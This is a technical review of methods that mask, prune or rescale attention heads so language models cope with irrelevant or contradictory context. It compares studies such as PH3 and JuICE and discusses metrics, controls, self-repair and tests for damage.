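Kukreja and colleagues tested fixed sets of heads on four tasks. GSM-DC adds irrelevant quantities to arithmetic word problems, and GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence. HotpotQA adds unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs to the two passages that contain the evidence, and PubMedQA adds unrelated research abstracts to the one a medical question is about. The table gives each intervention's recovery, which here means the share of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text that it restored.

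| Task | Masking 10 heads | Masking 20 heads | Clean-run replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Changing about 1% of the heads restores more than half of the loss, which is a strong result, but the figure for PubMedQA is doubtful. The paper's appendix gives a lower figure of 45.3% for masking ten heads on that task, and its accuracy figures for the individual models agree with this. Using the lower figure would reduce the mean to about 52%. The GSM-IC result covers only two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with recoveries of 70.6% and 46.4%.

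The benefit also varied with the amount of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, eight unrelated paragraphs reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. Four unrelated paragraphs reduced the model's accuracy from 68% to 44%, and the mask made no difference. With four paragraphs, the mask lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 50% to 46%. On PubMedQA, one unrelated abstract happened to raise Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask then lowered it to 57%. Applying the mask to every prompt would therefore reduce accuracy in some cases and improve it in others.

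Masking twenty heads did worse than masking ten because the larger set included heads that also retrieve answers from useful text. The mask blocked the whole context, including the passages with the evidence, so these heads could no longer retrieve it. Kukreja and colleagues had excluded such heads from the ten, whereas the twenty were simply those with the highest intrusion scores.

In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, when the context contained the answer, masking heads that ranked high only for retrieval lowered the answer's logit by 0.49, while masking heads that ranked high only for intrusion lowered it by 0.06. Twenty heads chosen with the same exclusion might therefore have done better, so the comparison between ten and twenty heads doesn't show that twenty is too many.

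Choosing between the two sets of heads by their effect on logits would have favored the wrong set. On simple facts with irrelevant text, masking the twenty heads raised the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for the ten, but masking the ten restored more accuracy on the real tasks.

Excluding retrieval heads also doesn't make it safe to mask the whole context. Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant passage and a true statement of the answer in the same prompt. Masking both lowered the answer's log-probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, even when the intervention excluded the strongest retrieval heads. Masking only the irrelevant part avoids this, but the method doesn't identify which part is irrelevant.

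### Replacing outputs with those from a clean run

The last column of the table comes from a much broader intervention. At each generated token, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the entire residual stream at the last position with its value from a run without the irrelevant text. They did this at layer 30 of 32 in three of the models and at layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. By then the model has almost finished computing the next token, so the replacement comes close to copying the clean run's answer. The 97.6% recovery is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that intervening on a few heads could restore as much.

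An operator who has the clean prompt can answer from it directly, so the method is useful mainly to researchers, who can use it to find how late in the model the damage is still reversible.

Replacing the outputs of heads alone can also remove useful information. In another experiment, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers, again at the last position, with their values from a run on the question alone. This restored 41% to 90% of the correct answer's lost logit in four of the five models, but failed in Qwen2.5-7B with a long irrelevant passage. When the context stated the answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the context's benefit in the four models and 33% in Qwen. The replacement outputs lacked the context's helpful information as well as the harmful.

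All these results concern irrelevant text, where the question and the model's training already determine the answer. Masking helps partly by strengthening what the heads read from the question, but in the arithmetic puzzle the rule can't be inferred from the question. Masking only 7 ? 2 = 5 is more promising in principle. If that line had 0.4 of a head's attention, blocking it would increase the weights on the three addition lines by two-thirds. But the operator would have to know which line was wrong, and could then delete it instead. Kukreja and colleagues did not test contradictory demonstrations, so their 56.9% can't be used to estimate how well masking would work on them.

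### When the context contradicts training

Other methods deal with prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "the capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. In the later layers, they found "memory heads", which promoted the answer from training, and "context heads", which promoted the answer in the prompt. Their method, PH3, finds both kinds by path patching and sets the unwanted ones to zero.

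To score a head for its use of context, PH3 runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an unknown token replaces "Rome". In a third run, it uses the original prompt again but gives the head being scored its output from the altered copy. Every other head is fixed at its original output. The score is the resulting fall in the probability of "Rome" relative to "Paris". A similar procedure scores heads for their use of memory. Jin and colleagues usually got the best results on these conflicts by pruning 5% of the heads, or about 50 in a model with 1,024.

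The tests covered eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, pruning heads to favor memory raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning heads to favor the context raised the share of answers based on it from 50.3% to 88.8%. These shifts are large, but the tests used only questions that the models already answered correctly without the false statement.

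The gains were smaller on open-domain questions with five retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.2 points in recall, which measures whether the response contains the correct answer. This includes the effect of an added instruction to rely on the passages. Their figures for the three models give an average improvement of 4.8 points for pruning alone. Pruning 3% of the heads worked better on this task than pruning 5%.

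Pruning sometimes left a model unable to give either the answer in its context or the one in its memory. Jin and colleagues pruned heads in OPT-1.3B to make it follow false statements about continents in its context, using heads they had chosen on data about capitals. The share of answers taken from the context fell from 80.8% to 44.1%, and the share from memory fell to 1.6%, so more than half of the responses matched neither source. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that pruned heads may have other functions and that the study did not measure how pruning affected the model's general abilities.

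Another of their experiments shows that a false sentence about a country's capital can still contain useful words. When GPT-2 XL answered correctly from memory, blocking the last position's attention to the false capital made the correct answer more likely. Blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the correct answer less likely, because the model also used that name to recall the fact. Masking a whole suspect passage can therefore remove useful cues.

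Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a true statement and a false one together, and it chose the answer that matched its training 97.6% of the time. Training can't settle the arithmetic puzzle this way.

### Running the model twice

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the division into memory heads and context heads is unreliable. They studied four influential heads in Google's Gemma-2B. When the false context was a single sentence, zeroing any one of the heads raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When it was a coherent paragraph, zeroing two of the four lowered that probability, by 0.13 for one and 0.17 for the other. The same head can support either the model's memory or the context, depending on what it receives from earlier layers.

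Interventions on several heads are hard to combine because editing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then no longer behave in the way that made them targets. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much zeroing each one alone increased the probability of the correct answer after a false paragraph. That probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 with the top head zeroed and 0.24 with the top three zeroed, but it fell to 0.14 with the top ten zeroed.

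Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), tries to avoid this interference. It first selects heads on only four examples, keeping those that help with every type of conflict when rescaled. It retains the top 5 or 10, depending on the size of the model. On a new prompt, the first run leaves the model intact and saves the outputs *ô<sub>h</sub>* of the chosen heads. The second run adds a scaled copy of each saved output:

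$$o_h\leftarrow o_h+\beta\,\hat o_h$$

The scale *β* is positive for heads that JuICE strengthens and negative for heads that it suppresses. Li and colleagues chose both values using validation data.

Suppose a late head favours the false answer by 0.8 in the first run. In the second run, after changes to an earlier head, it favours the correct answer by 0.5. Zeroing the head would discard that 0.5. JuICE with *β* = −1 keeps it and subtracts the output saved from the first run, so the head favours the correct answer by 1.3. Li and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer, where subtracting both heads' saved outputs produces the correct answer but deleting both heads does not.

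The table gives average accuracy on six kinds of fact. The heads were chosen using only questions about capitals. The one-run version rescales the same heads without a preliminary run.

| Model | Method | No false context | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| | PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| | One-run version | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
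| | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 78.7% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| | PH3 | 80.7% | 78.1% | 39.2% |
| | One-run version | 80.2% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| | JuICE | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

The second run made a large difference in Gemma-2B and a smaller one in Llama-3-8B. PH3 also made Gemma-2B's answers worse when there was no false context, but JuICE did not. JuICE worked less well in some other models, reaching only 50.2% with false paragraphs in Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters).

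Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation, and the saved outputs take up memory. The correction depends on the prompt, so an engineer can't build it into the weights like a fixed scale. The engineer also has to choose whether JuICE favours the context or the model's memory. In these tests the context was always false when it disagreed with the model, and the same settings would suppress a correct update to an outdated fact. Li and colleagues exclude contradictions between parts of the context from their study. Neither setting works when demonstrations alone define the rule, because favouring the context strengthens both competing rules and favouring memory strengthens neither.

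*Where Knowledge Collides* reuses JuICE for contradictions stored in a model's own weights. It trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on texts that disagree, such as two biographies naming different universities for the same invented person. It then measured how often an intervention on up to 30 heads switched the model from one stored answer to the other. For invented people, zeroing succeeded in 42.5% to 64.6% of cases and JuICE in 83.9% to 99.4%. Both methods succeeded less often on facts about real people and events, zeroing in 33.1% to 51.6% of cases and JuICE in 48.3% to 77.7%.

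The study also provides independent evidence that heads with mixed functions are a problem for zeroing. Excluding heads that supported both answers raised the success rate of zeroing on invented people to between 67% and 99%. This didn't help on real facts, where fewer heads supported only one answer.

The comparison favours JuICE in one respect. JuICE amplified fivefold the heads that supported the desired answer, while zeroing removed heads that supported the other answer. The gap may therefore partly reflect the difference between amplifying and suppressing heads. The study also used both candidate answers to choose heads separately for each question, but an operator who doesn't know the correct answer can't do this.

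### What each form needs

When demonstrations contradict one another, replacing a head's output with a constant is a sensible first test because it doesn't require knowing which demonstration is wrong. An average or an optimised constant should disturb the model less than a zero and takes little more effort. Among the studies compared here, only Jiao and colleagues intervened on heads when contradictory demonstrations were the sole source of the rule. They got modest gains from masking heads but did not compare masking with the other forms.

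| Intervention | Needed at run time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Edited weights | Shifted models between memory and context in Jin and colleagues' tests, but sometimes produced neither answer |
| Average or optimised constant | Edited weights and an added constant | Much smaller disturbance than zeroing in GPT-2 small (Li and Janson) |
| Rescaling | Edited weights | 59.4% accuracy after a false sentence in Gemma-2B, against 11.3% without it (Li and colleagues) |
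| Targeted attention masking | Separate masks for each head; position of the suspect text | Restored 56.9% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text (Kukreja and colleagues) |
| JuICE | Two runs; a decision to trust memory or context | 75.3% accuracy after a false sentence in Gemma-2B (Li and colleagues) |
| Clean-run replacement | A clean version of the prompt and a second run | Restored 97.6% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, by replacing the whole residual stream at the last position (Kukreja and colleagues) |

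## Testing whether the intervention works and what it damages

A head mask that raises accuracy on corrupted prompts can still make a system worse, because it also changes the answers to other prompts. An acceptance test runs the intact model and the masked model on the same prompts and measures at least each model's accuracy on clean prompts and on corrupted ones. The same test works for rescaling a head or limiting which tokens it can attend to.

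### Five figures for one result

Suppose an intact model answers 90% of clean prompts and 60% of corrupted prompts correctly. With the mask, it answers 87% of clean prompts and 66% of corrupted prompts correctly. In the intact model, the correct answer leads its rival by an average of 4.0 logits on clean prompts and 1.0 on corrupted prompts. The mask raises the lead on corrupted prompts to 4.6. These numbers are invented, but published studies use the formulas in the table.

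| Measure | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 66 − 60 | 6 points | Liu and Chu |
| Relative improvement | 6 / 60 | 10% | Jiao and colleagues |
| Recovered loss | 6 / (90 − 60) | 20% | Kukreja and colleagues |
| Gap reduction | (30 − 21) / 30 | 30% | Halawi and colleagues |
| Margin recovery | (4.6 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) | 120% | Zheng and Shi |

The same mask scores anywhere from 10% to 120%, depending on the metric. The best published figures are about 11% for relative improvement, 39% for gap reduction, 57% for recovered loss and 146% for margin recovery. Because these are different metrics, the figures couldn't be ranked against each other even if the tasks were the same.

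Each percentage also has a weakness. Relative improvement depends on the starting point, so a gain of 6 points is 10% for a model that starts at 60% and 20% for one that starts at 30%. Recovered loss doesn't measure accuracy on clean prompts, so it would still be 20% if the masked model's accuracy on them fell to 50%. Margin recovery can rise without any gain in accuracy, because it includes larger leads for the correct answer on prompts that the model already answered correctly.

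Gap reduction can improve because the intervention does damage. If the mask left accuracy on corrupted prompts at 60% and lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 90% to 80%, the gap would shrink by a third even though accuracy improved on neither kind of prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes a similar effect. Its score for in-context learning compares how well a model predicts early and late words in a text, and removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to raise that score. One explanation is that the removal harmed ordinary prediction, which left more for the context to improve.

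A report on a mask should therefore give all four accuracies, along with the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If the mask gains *G* points on corrupted prompts and loses *L* points on clean ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share *p* of corrupted prompts satisfies

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

In the example, this is 3/(3 + 6), or one prompt in three.

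### Controls

The test questions must not be used at any stage of selecting the heads, including choosing how many to mask. Niu and colleagues did not use their test set to train their mask or choose its settings. Yin and Steinhardt went further and separated whole tasks. They scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks, then measured the effect of removing heads on 11 of the remaining tasks and 8 new ones.

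Using the same questions to choose the best mask and to measure its gain exaggerates that gain. Jiao and colleagues report six results for each model, covering two kinds of head and three mask sizes, mostly with an uncertainty of about 1.5%. If none of the six masks had any real effect and their errors were independent, the best of the six would still show a gain of about 1.9% on average.

Comparing the mask with silencing random heads shows whether the choice of heads matters, but silencing random heads can do so much harm that a useless mask looks good by comparison. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) silenced 50 random heads in each of two models and tested them on school mathematics problems in several languages. Average accuracy fell by 11.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 18.7 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the loss was 6.0 points in English and 34.0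 in Swahili.

The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found a few "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers, that many abilities depend on. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either of two heads in the second layer lowered average accuracy on mathematics by about 81 points. Ten heads drawn at random from all 1,024 would include at least one of the two in about 2% of draws, which would lower the control's accuracy by 1.6 points when averaged over draws. A mask confined to late layers can't include either head, so the comparison would unfairly favour it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* avoids this by removing as many random heads as selected heads in each layer, and it also reports the intact model's score.

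Comparing the selected heads with one random set is also not enough. Even with 19 random sets from the same layers, the selected heads would beat all of them one time in 20 by luck alone. Reporting the spread of the random results would show whether one disastrous set accounts for most of the average loss.

Even with a good random control, the intervention must also be compared with the intact model. With distracting context, the shared mask that Liu and Chu tested beat random masks of the same size by nearly 6 points, but the intact model by only 3.8. Without context, the shared mask lowered scores by 2.3 points on average, and the random masks lowered them by 4.1. But in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the shared mask lowered scores by 8.7 points and the random masks by 4.6, so operators need the result for their own model.

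The measured effect can also vary greatly between selection runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ran its selection three times for each skill. Removing the five heads selected for swearing in Qwen2.5-14B lowered the swearing score by 32.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30.2, so a single run could have shown a very large effect or almost none.

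### Other components can offset a removed head

Removing a head often changes the answer less than the head's own output would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers in a model recalling facts. When the researchers knocked out one layer, another layer's effect increased and made up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They first used direct logit attribution to calculate each head's direct effect, *DE*, on the correct token's logit. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the logit changed:

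$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the amount that later components made up. In Rushing and Nanda's tests, the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so replacing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

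Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size scales up the other contributions. Suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and normalisation scales up the rest by a factor of 1.05. The new logit is 11.5 × 1.05, or about 12.08, which is higher than before even though the head was helping.

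This rescaling multiplies the differences between logits by the same factor, so it can increase the top answer's lead but can't change which answer is on top. A mask can therefore increase the margin without correcting any errors, which is another reason to judge it by accuracy. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also found that setting a head's output to zero can change the size of the stream more than replacing it with an average.

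### Every removal has a strength

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account of self-repair. They argue that the later components already respond to the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on when something goes missing, and that their response changes in proportion as the signal weakens.

To test this, they gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues disturbed these neurons by a controlled amount. If a neuron has the value *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, setting it to *v* gives the dose

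$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, well past a full reversal. If the two values are 2.2 and 1.8, zeroing gives a dose of −10. Setting the neuron to 2, the midpoint of both pairs, gives a dose of 0 in each case, but an average over many prompts won't match every pair's midpoint. Zeroing and averaging therefore disturb the model by amounts that vary between prompts and that the researcher doesn't control.

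Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. The units were neurons and parts of layer or head outputs that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". For doses between −1 and 1, a straight line described most of them well:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant own<sub>r</sub> is what unit *r* contributes when the dose is 0, and *γ<sub>r</sub>* is the slope of its response to the disturbed signal. For example, a unit with a constant of 1 and a slope of −1.5 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed and 2.5 when the signal is reversed. The unit appears to compensate for the disturbance, but its constant and slope are the same in all three cases.

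Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 units, which worked against the signal, and positive in 16, which passed it on. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs concern truth and falsity, so the balance between the two groups may be different elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change they checked. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while reversing a signal may not.

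### Reading a gain from masking

If wrong rules behave in the same way, adding up what each masked head contributes to a wrong answer will overestimate the benefit of masking. Suppose a head adds 0.8 to the wrong answer's logit, and a later component subtracts 0.3 in response. Masking the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.5.

A small gain is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant, and a large gain from zeroing may come from disturbing the model more than intended. Testing several strengths helps to separate these cases. With paired prompts, an engineer can move a head's output gradually from its corrupted value to its clean one:

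$$o_h(k)=o_h^{\text{corrupt}}+k\left(o_h^{\text{clean}}-o_h^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

Here *k* runs from 0 to 1. If the head carries the wrong rule, the wrong answer's lead should shrink steadily as *k* rises. If zeroing the head helps much more than *k* = 1, the extra gain comes from something other than undoing the wrong demonstration. Like any replacement from a clean run, this one is only for testing.

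The engineer also has to test the whole mask together, because adding up the results for single heads doesn't give the mask's effect. When two neurons carried the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakly disturbing both changed later units by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. *Causal Head Gating* found that models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. If a second set can carry the wrong rule, silencing the first may have little effect.

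It is unknown how far this applies to demonstration conflict. In their main experiments, Ahmad and colleagues used no demonstrations and read a true or false verdict at a single token. They disturbed neurons in the four larger models and tested heads only in GPT-2 Small, on sentences about who gave something to whom. Seven of the ten heads that the disturbance could reach followed the straight line. Nobody has shown that later components counteract a wrong arithmetic rule in proportion to its strength, or that the pattern lasts through hundreds of tokens of written reasoning.

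### Heads that spread errors may also do the learning

Function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task as a whole, are the likeliest to carry the right rule as well as the wrong one. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers among ten demonstrations so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average *ā* over intact prompts for the same task and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

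$$S_{FV}=P(y\mid\text{shuffled},\,o_h=\bar a)-P(y\mid\text{shuffled})$$

A high score means the head's output alone can restore some of the model's ability to do the task. The difference in harm between removing these heads and removing induction heads grew with model size.

Which heads look important also depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt measured both the accuracy of answers after ten demonstrations and how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed the second measure more than removing function-vector heads did. A mask that spares function-vector heads could therefore pass a test with short answers and still impair the model's use of a long text.

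Jiao and colleagues do not report whether their vulnerability and susceptible heads are also function-vector heads. An engineer can check for overlap before running any larger test. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% by function-vector score are about 20 heads, and a mask of ten random heads would contain 0.2 of them on average. A mask that contains three or four of them is likely to damage learning from correct demonstrations.

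Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide in-context learning differently, into task recognition and task learning. Task recognition is identifying the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning is inferring from the demonstrations which inputs go with which answer. They scored attention heads for each role by comparing the heads' outputs with the directions in the residual stream that represent the possible answers.

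The next experiment silenced the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama-3-8B, using eight demonstrations and seven classification datasets. Without the task-recognition heads, the share of responses that were an allowed label fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the task-learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30 points. A triage test should therefore count separately how often the output is one of the five urgency levels and how often it is the correct level.

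We can infer that susceptible heads are especially likely to include task-learning heads, although neither study compares the two groups. Both scores depend on how strongly a head supports the correct answer over the wrong ones, and that support can fall sharply only if the head's output affects the choice between them. Yang and colleagues found that task-learning heads varied greatly between datasets, whereas task-recognition heads were more consistent, so a mask that is harmless on one kind of record may do harm on another.

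Masking can also improve performance on a task without resolving any conflict. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected heads to silence or keep and got models to perform particular tasks with no instruction in the prompt. Silencing heads outside the group that a task depends on could raise performance on that task. A mask selected on arithmetic prompts might therefore make a model more likely to do arithmetic, or to add, whatever the demonstrations show.

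Removing the demonstrations would show whether the mask makes the model favor one rule. In the hidden-operation task, a model without demonstrations has no basis for choosing addition over subtraction or multiplication. If the intact model adds in 35% of such prompts and the masked model adds in 60%, the mask has built in a preference for addition. That preference would look like resistance to corruption on a test where addition is usually the rule most demonstrations follow, so the test should make each rule correct equally often.

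### Tests for damage

Each row of the table describes a set of prompts to run with and without the mask.

| Prompts | What to count | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations correct | Right answers; answers outside the allowed options | Poorer learning from examples |
| No demonstrations | How often each answer or rule appears | A built-in preference |
| Answer stated only in a supplied passage | Right answers | Loss of useful evidence |
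| Tasks with long answers | Right answers; repetition; unfinished answers | Breakdown as the text grows |
| Other skills the system needs | A separate score for each skill | Loss of one ability |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Refusals of each kind | Weaker safety behaviour or needless refusals |

The set of prompts with correct demonstrations has to be large enough to detect small losses, because the mask has no demonstration errors to counteract there but can still do harm. Suppose the mask changes 4% of the answers, improving as many as it worsens. Showing with 95% confidence that the net loss is below one percentage point would then take about 1,100 prompts, far more than the 60 questions in Operator Induction.

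To test whether the model still uses useful evidence, the passage should contain something the model can't know from training, such as a rule invented for the test. In triage, this test would check whether the masked model still follows the guideline sections in its prompt. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* silenced 50 retrieval heads, which copy information from the context. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on questions about a supplied passage fell from 31.7 to 23.5, compared with 30.2 when random heads were silenced. Silencing the retrieval heads also cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 60.7% to 13.1%, so heads that seem to serve only retrieval can matter for other tasks.

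Long answers need a separate test because damage can build up. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that the harm from removing induction heads kept growing at later positions in a text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. Silencing one universal head made Llama-3.1-8B often repeat a single sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems. On one set of programming tasks, the model wrote the same function for testing prime numbers regardless of the question. Scoring only the first answer token would miss these failures, and an average score might hide them if only a few outputs break down.

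General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing each skill. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed five mathematics heads from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 60.5 points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0. A hospital that checked only such an average could deploy a model that can no longer calculate a dose.

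A benchmark's format can also exaggerate the damage. In the 1B and 3B Llama-3.2 models, removing a single head lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge exam to near chance but hardly changed results on other general benchmarks. Accuracy on a second multiple-choice exam also fell to chance, so the head may handle the multiple-choice format rather than the knowledge. The damage test should therefore use the same format as the questions the model will get in use.

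*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* notes that suppressing parts of a model can weaken its safety behaviour. The engineer should rerun the refusal tests that the intact model passed. The tests should also include harmless requests on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### When the dissenting example is right

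All the demonstrations in a prompt can be accurate records and still disagree, because the rule changed between them. Suppose a hospital halves the recommended dose of an invented drug from 10 to 5 milligrams per kilogram. A system retrieves four past cases and asks for the dose for a child who weighs 16 kilograms:

`12 kg: 120 mg`
`18 kg: 180 mg`
`15 kg: 75 mg`
`20 kg: 200 mg`
`16 kg: ?`

The third case follows the new guideline and gives 80 milligrams. The other three give 160, twice the recommended dose. As in the arithmetic puzzle with 7 ? 2 = 5, one example disagrees with the rest, but here that example is correct.

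A mask tuned to favour majorities could worsen a model's answers when the majority rule is wrong. Jiao and colleagues made the majority rule correct in every prompt, so they did not measure this risk. Their susceptibility score gives a reason to take the risk seriously. A head that responds properly to a new guideline would score high, because its support for the majority rule would fall, and masking that head would remove the response.

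Mixed prompts of this kind could be common after a guideline changes. If 10% of the stored cases follow the new guideline and the system retrieves four at random, 29% of prompts will contain exactly one new case and 5% will contain two or more. The earlier calculation that favoured addition by 324 to 1 doesn't apply, because it assumed that each demonstration goes wrong independently, whereas a guideline change makes all the old cases wrong at once.

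Weights and doses alone can't show whether the dissenting case is a mistake or a new rule, so a fair test has to include evidence that can, such as dates on the cases and a notice of the change. Half the prompts should show that the dissenting case is right, and half that it is an error. The two halves should otherwise match in wording and in the position of the dissenting case.

The engineer then measures how often the model follows the dissenting case in each half. Suppose the intact model follows the case 70% of the time when the case is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the mask lowers these figures to 60% and 20%, the model has only become less responsive to dissent, and overall accuracy is unchanged. If the figures are 70% and 20%, the mask has helped the model reject errors without making it less likely to accept corrections.

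A mask can leave accuracy unchanged and still increase harm if one of the two mistakes is more harmful than the other. Suppose a mask moves equal shares of answers away from the dissenting case in both halves, and missing a new guideline does five times as much harm as copying an isolated error. The mask then increases total harm if the dissenting case is right in more than one in six conflicting prompts.

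## Changing the architecture or the training instead

Jiao and colleagues suggest that their findings could guide the design of architectures that handle conflicting evidence better, but they don't build one. Existing designs address two of the faults the paper describes: models weigh some positions in the prompt more than others, and attention heads attend to misleading text. Further training can also change how heads use demonstrations. Most of these methods come from work on other problems, such as reordered or irrelevant text, so they may plausibly help with conflicting demonstrations, but this mostly hasn't been shown.

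### Why position matters to a transformer

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering demonstrations can change accuracy about as much as replacing them, both in open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-5. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tried three prompt changes that told the model to use all its examples and found no consistent gain in accuracy. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which only a change to the position mechanism reliably removed order effects.

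*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to two parts of the transformer, causal attention and position encoding. Causal attention lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so in the arithmetic prompt the fourth demonstration can attend to the other three, but the first can't attend to any of them. Information from 8 ? 6 = 14 can therefore reach the end through any of the later lines, while information from 9 ? 4 = 13 has fewer routes. Rotary position encoding, the most common kind, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and the match between them tends to weaken with distance. In a test with 20 documents, causal attention mostly favoured documents near the start, and rotary encoding mostly favoured those near the end.

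*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) also identifies causal attention as the main reason accuracy depends on the order of the passage, the question and the answer options. The balance between the two influences varies, which may help explain why the worst position for a bad demonstration differs between models. When Wang and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two responses, larger models tended to favour the first and smaller models the second.

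### Making attention independent of order

PINE changes how a trained model runs without changing its weights. The person running the model marks where each document begins and ends. In a few-shot prompt, each demonstration would count as a document. PINE lets the tokens in each document attend to every other document. Within a document, attention stays causal, so the model can still distinguish 7 ? 2 from 2 ? 7.

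PINE then assigns new positions. When document *a* reads document *b*, it calculates an importance score from the queries and keys before position encoding:

$$\text{Importance}(a,b)=\frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{i\in a}\sum_{j\in b}\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i k_j^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Documents with higher scores get positions closer to the reader. Each token after the documents, including each one the model generates, ranks them in the same way. Because the scores don't depend on the documents' original order, the new positions don't either. At every layer, if the inputs don't depend on that order, neither do the outputs. The guarantee requires changing every head in every layer, so an engineer can't limit the change to a few vulnerability heads.

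On reasoning problems, Llama-3-70B picked the better response 87.8% of the time when it came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it did so 87.6% of the time in either order. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 8.7 points over a shuffled order, which scored 78.9%. That baseline is oddly low, because a random mixture of the two orders should score close to their mean of 84.1%. The real gain may be nearer 3.5 points. On questions with retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20.

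PINE took about twice the normal run time with two responses and eight times with 20 documents, though the code was not optimised. Wang and colleagues did not test it on demonstrations.

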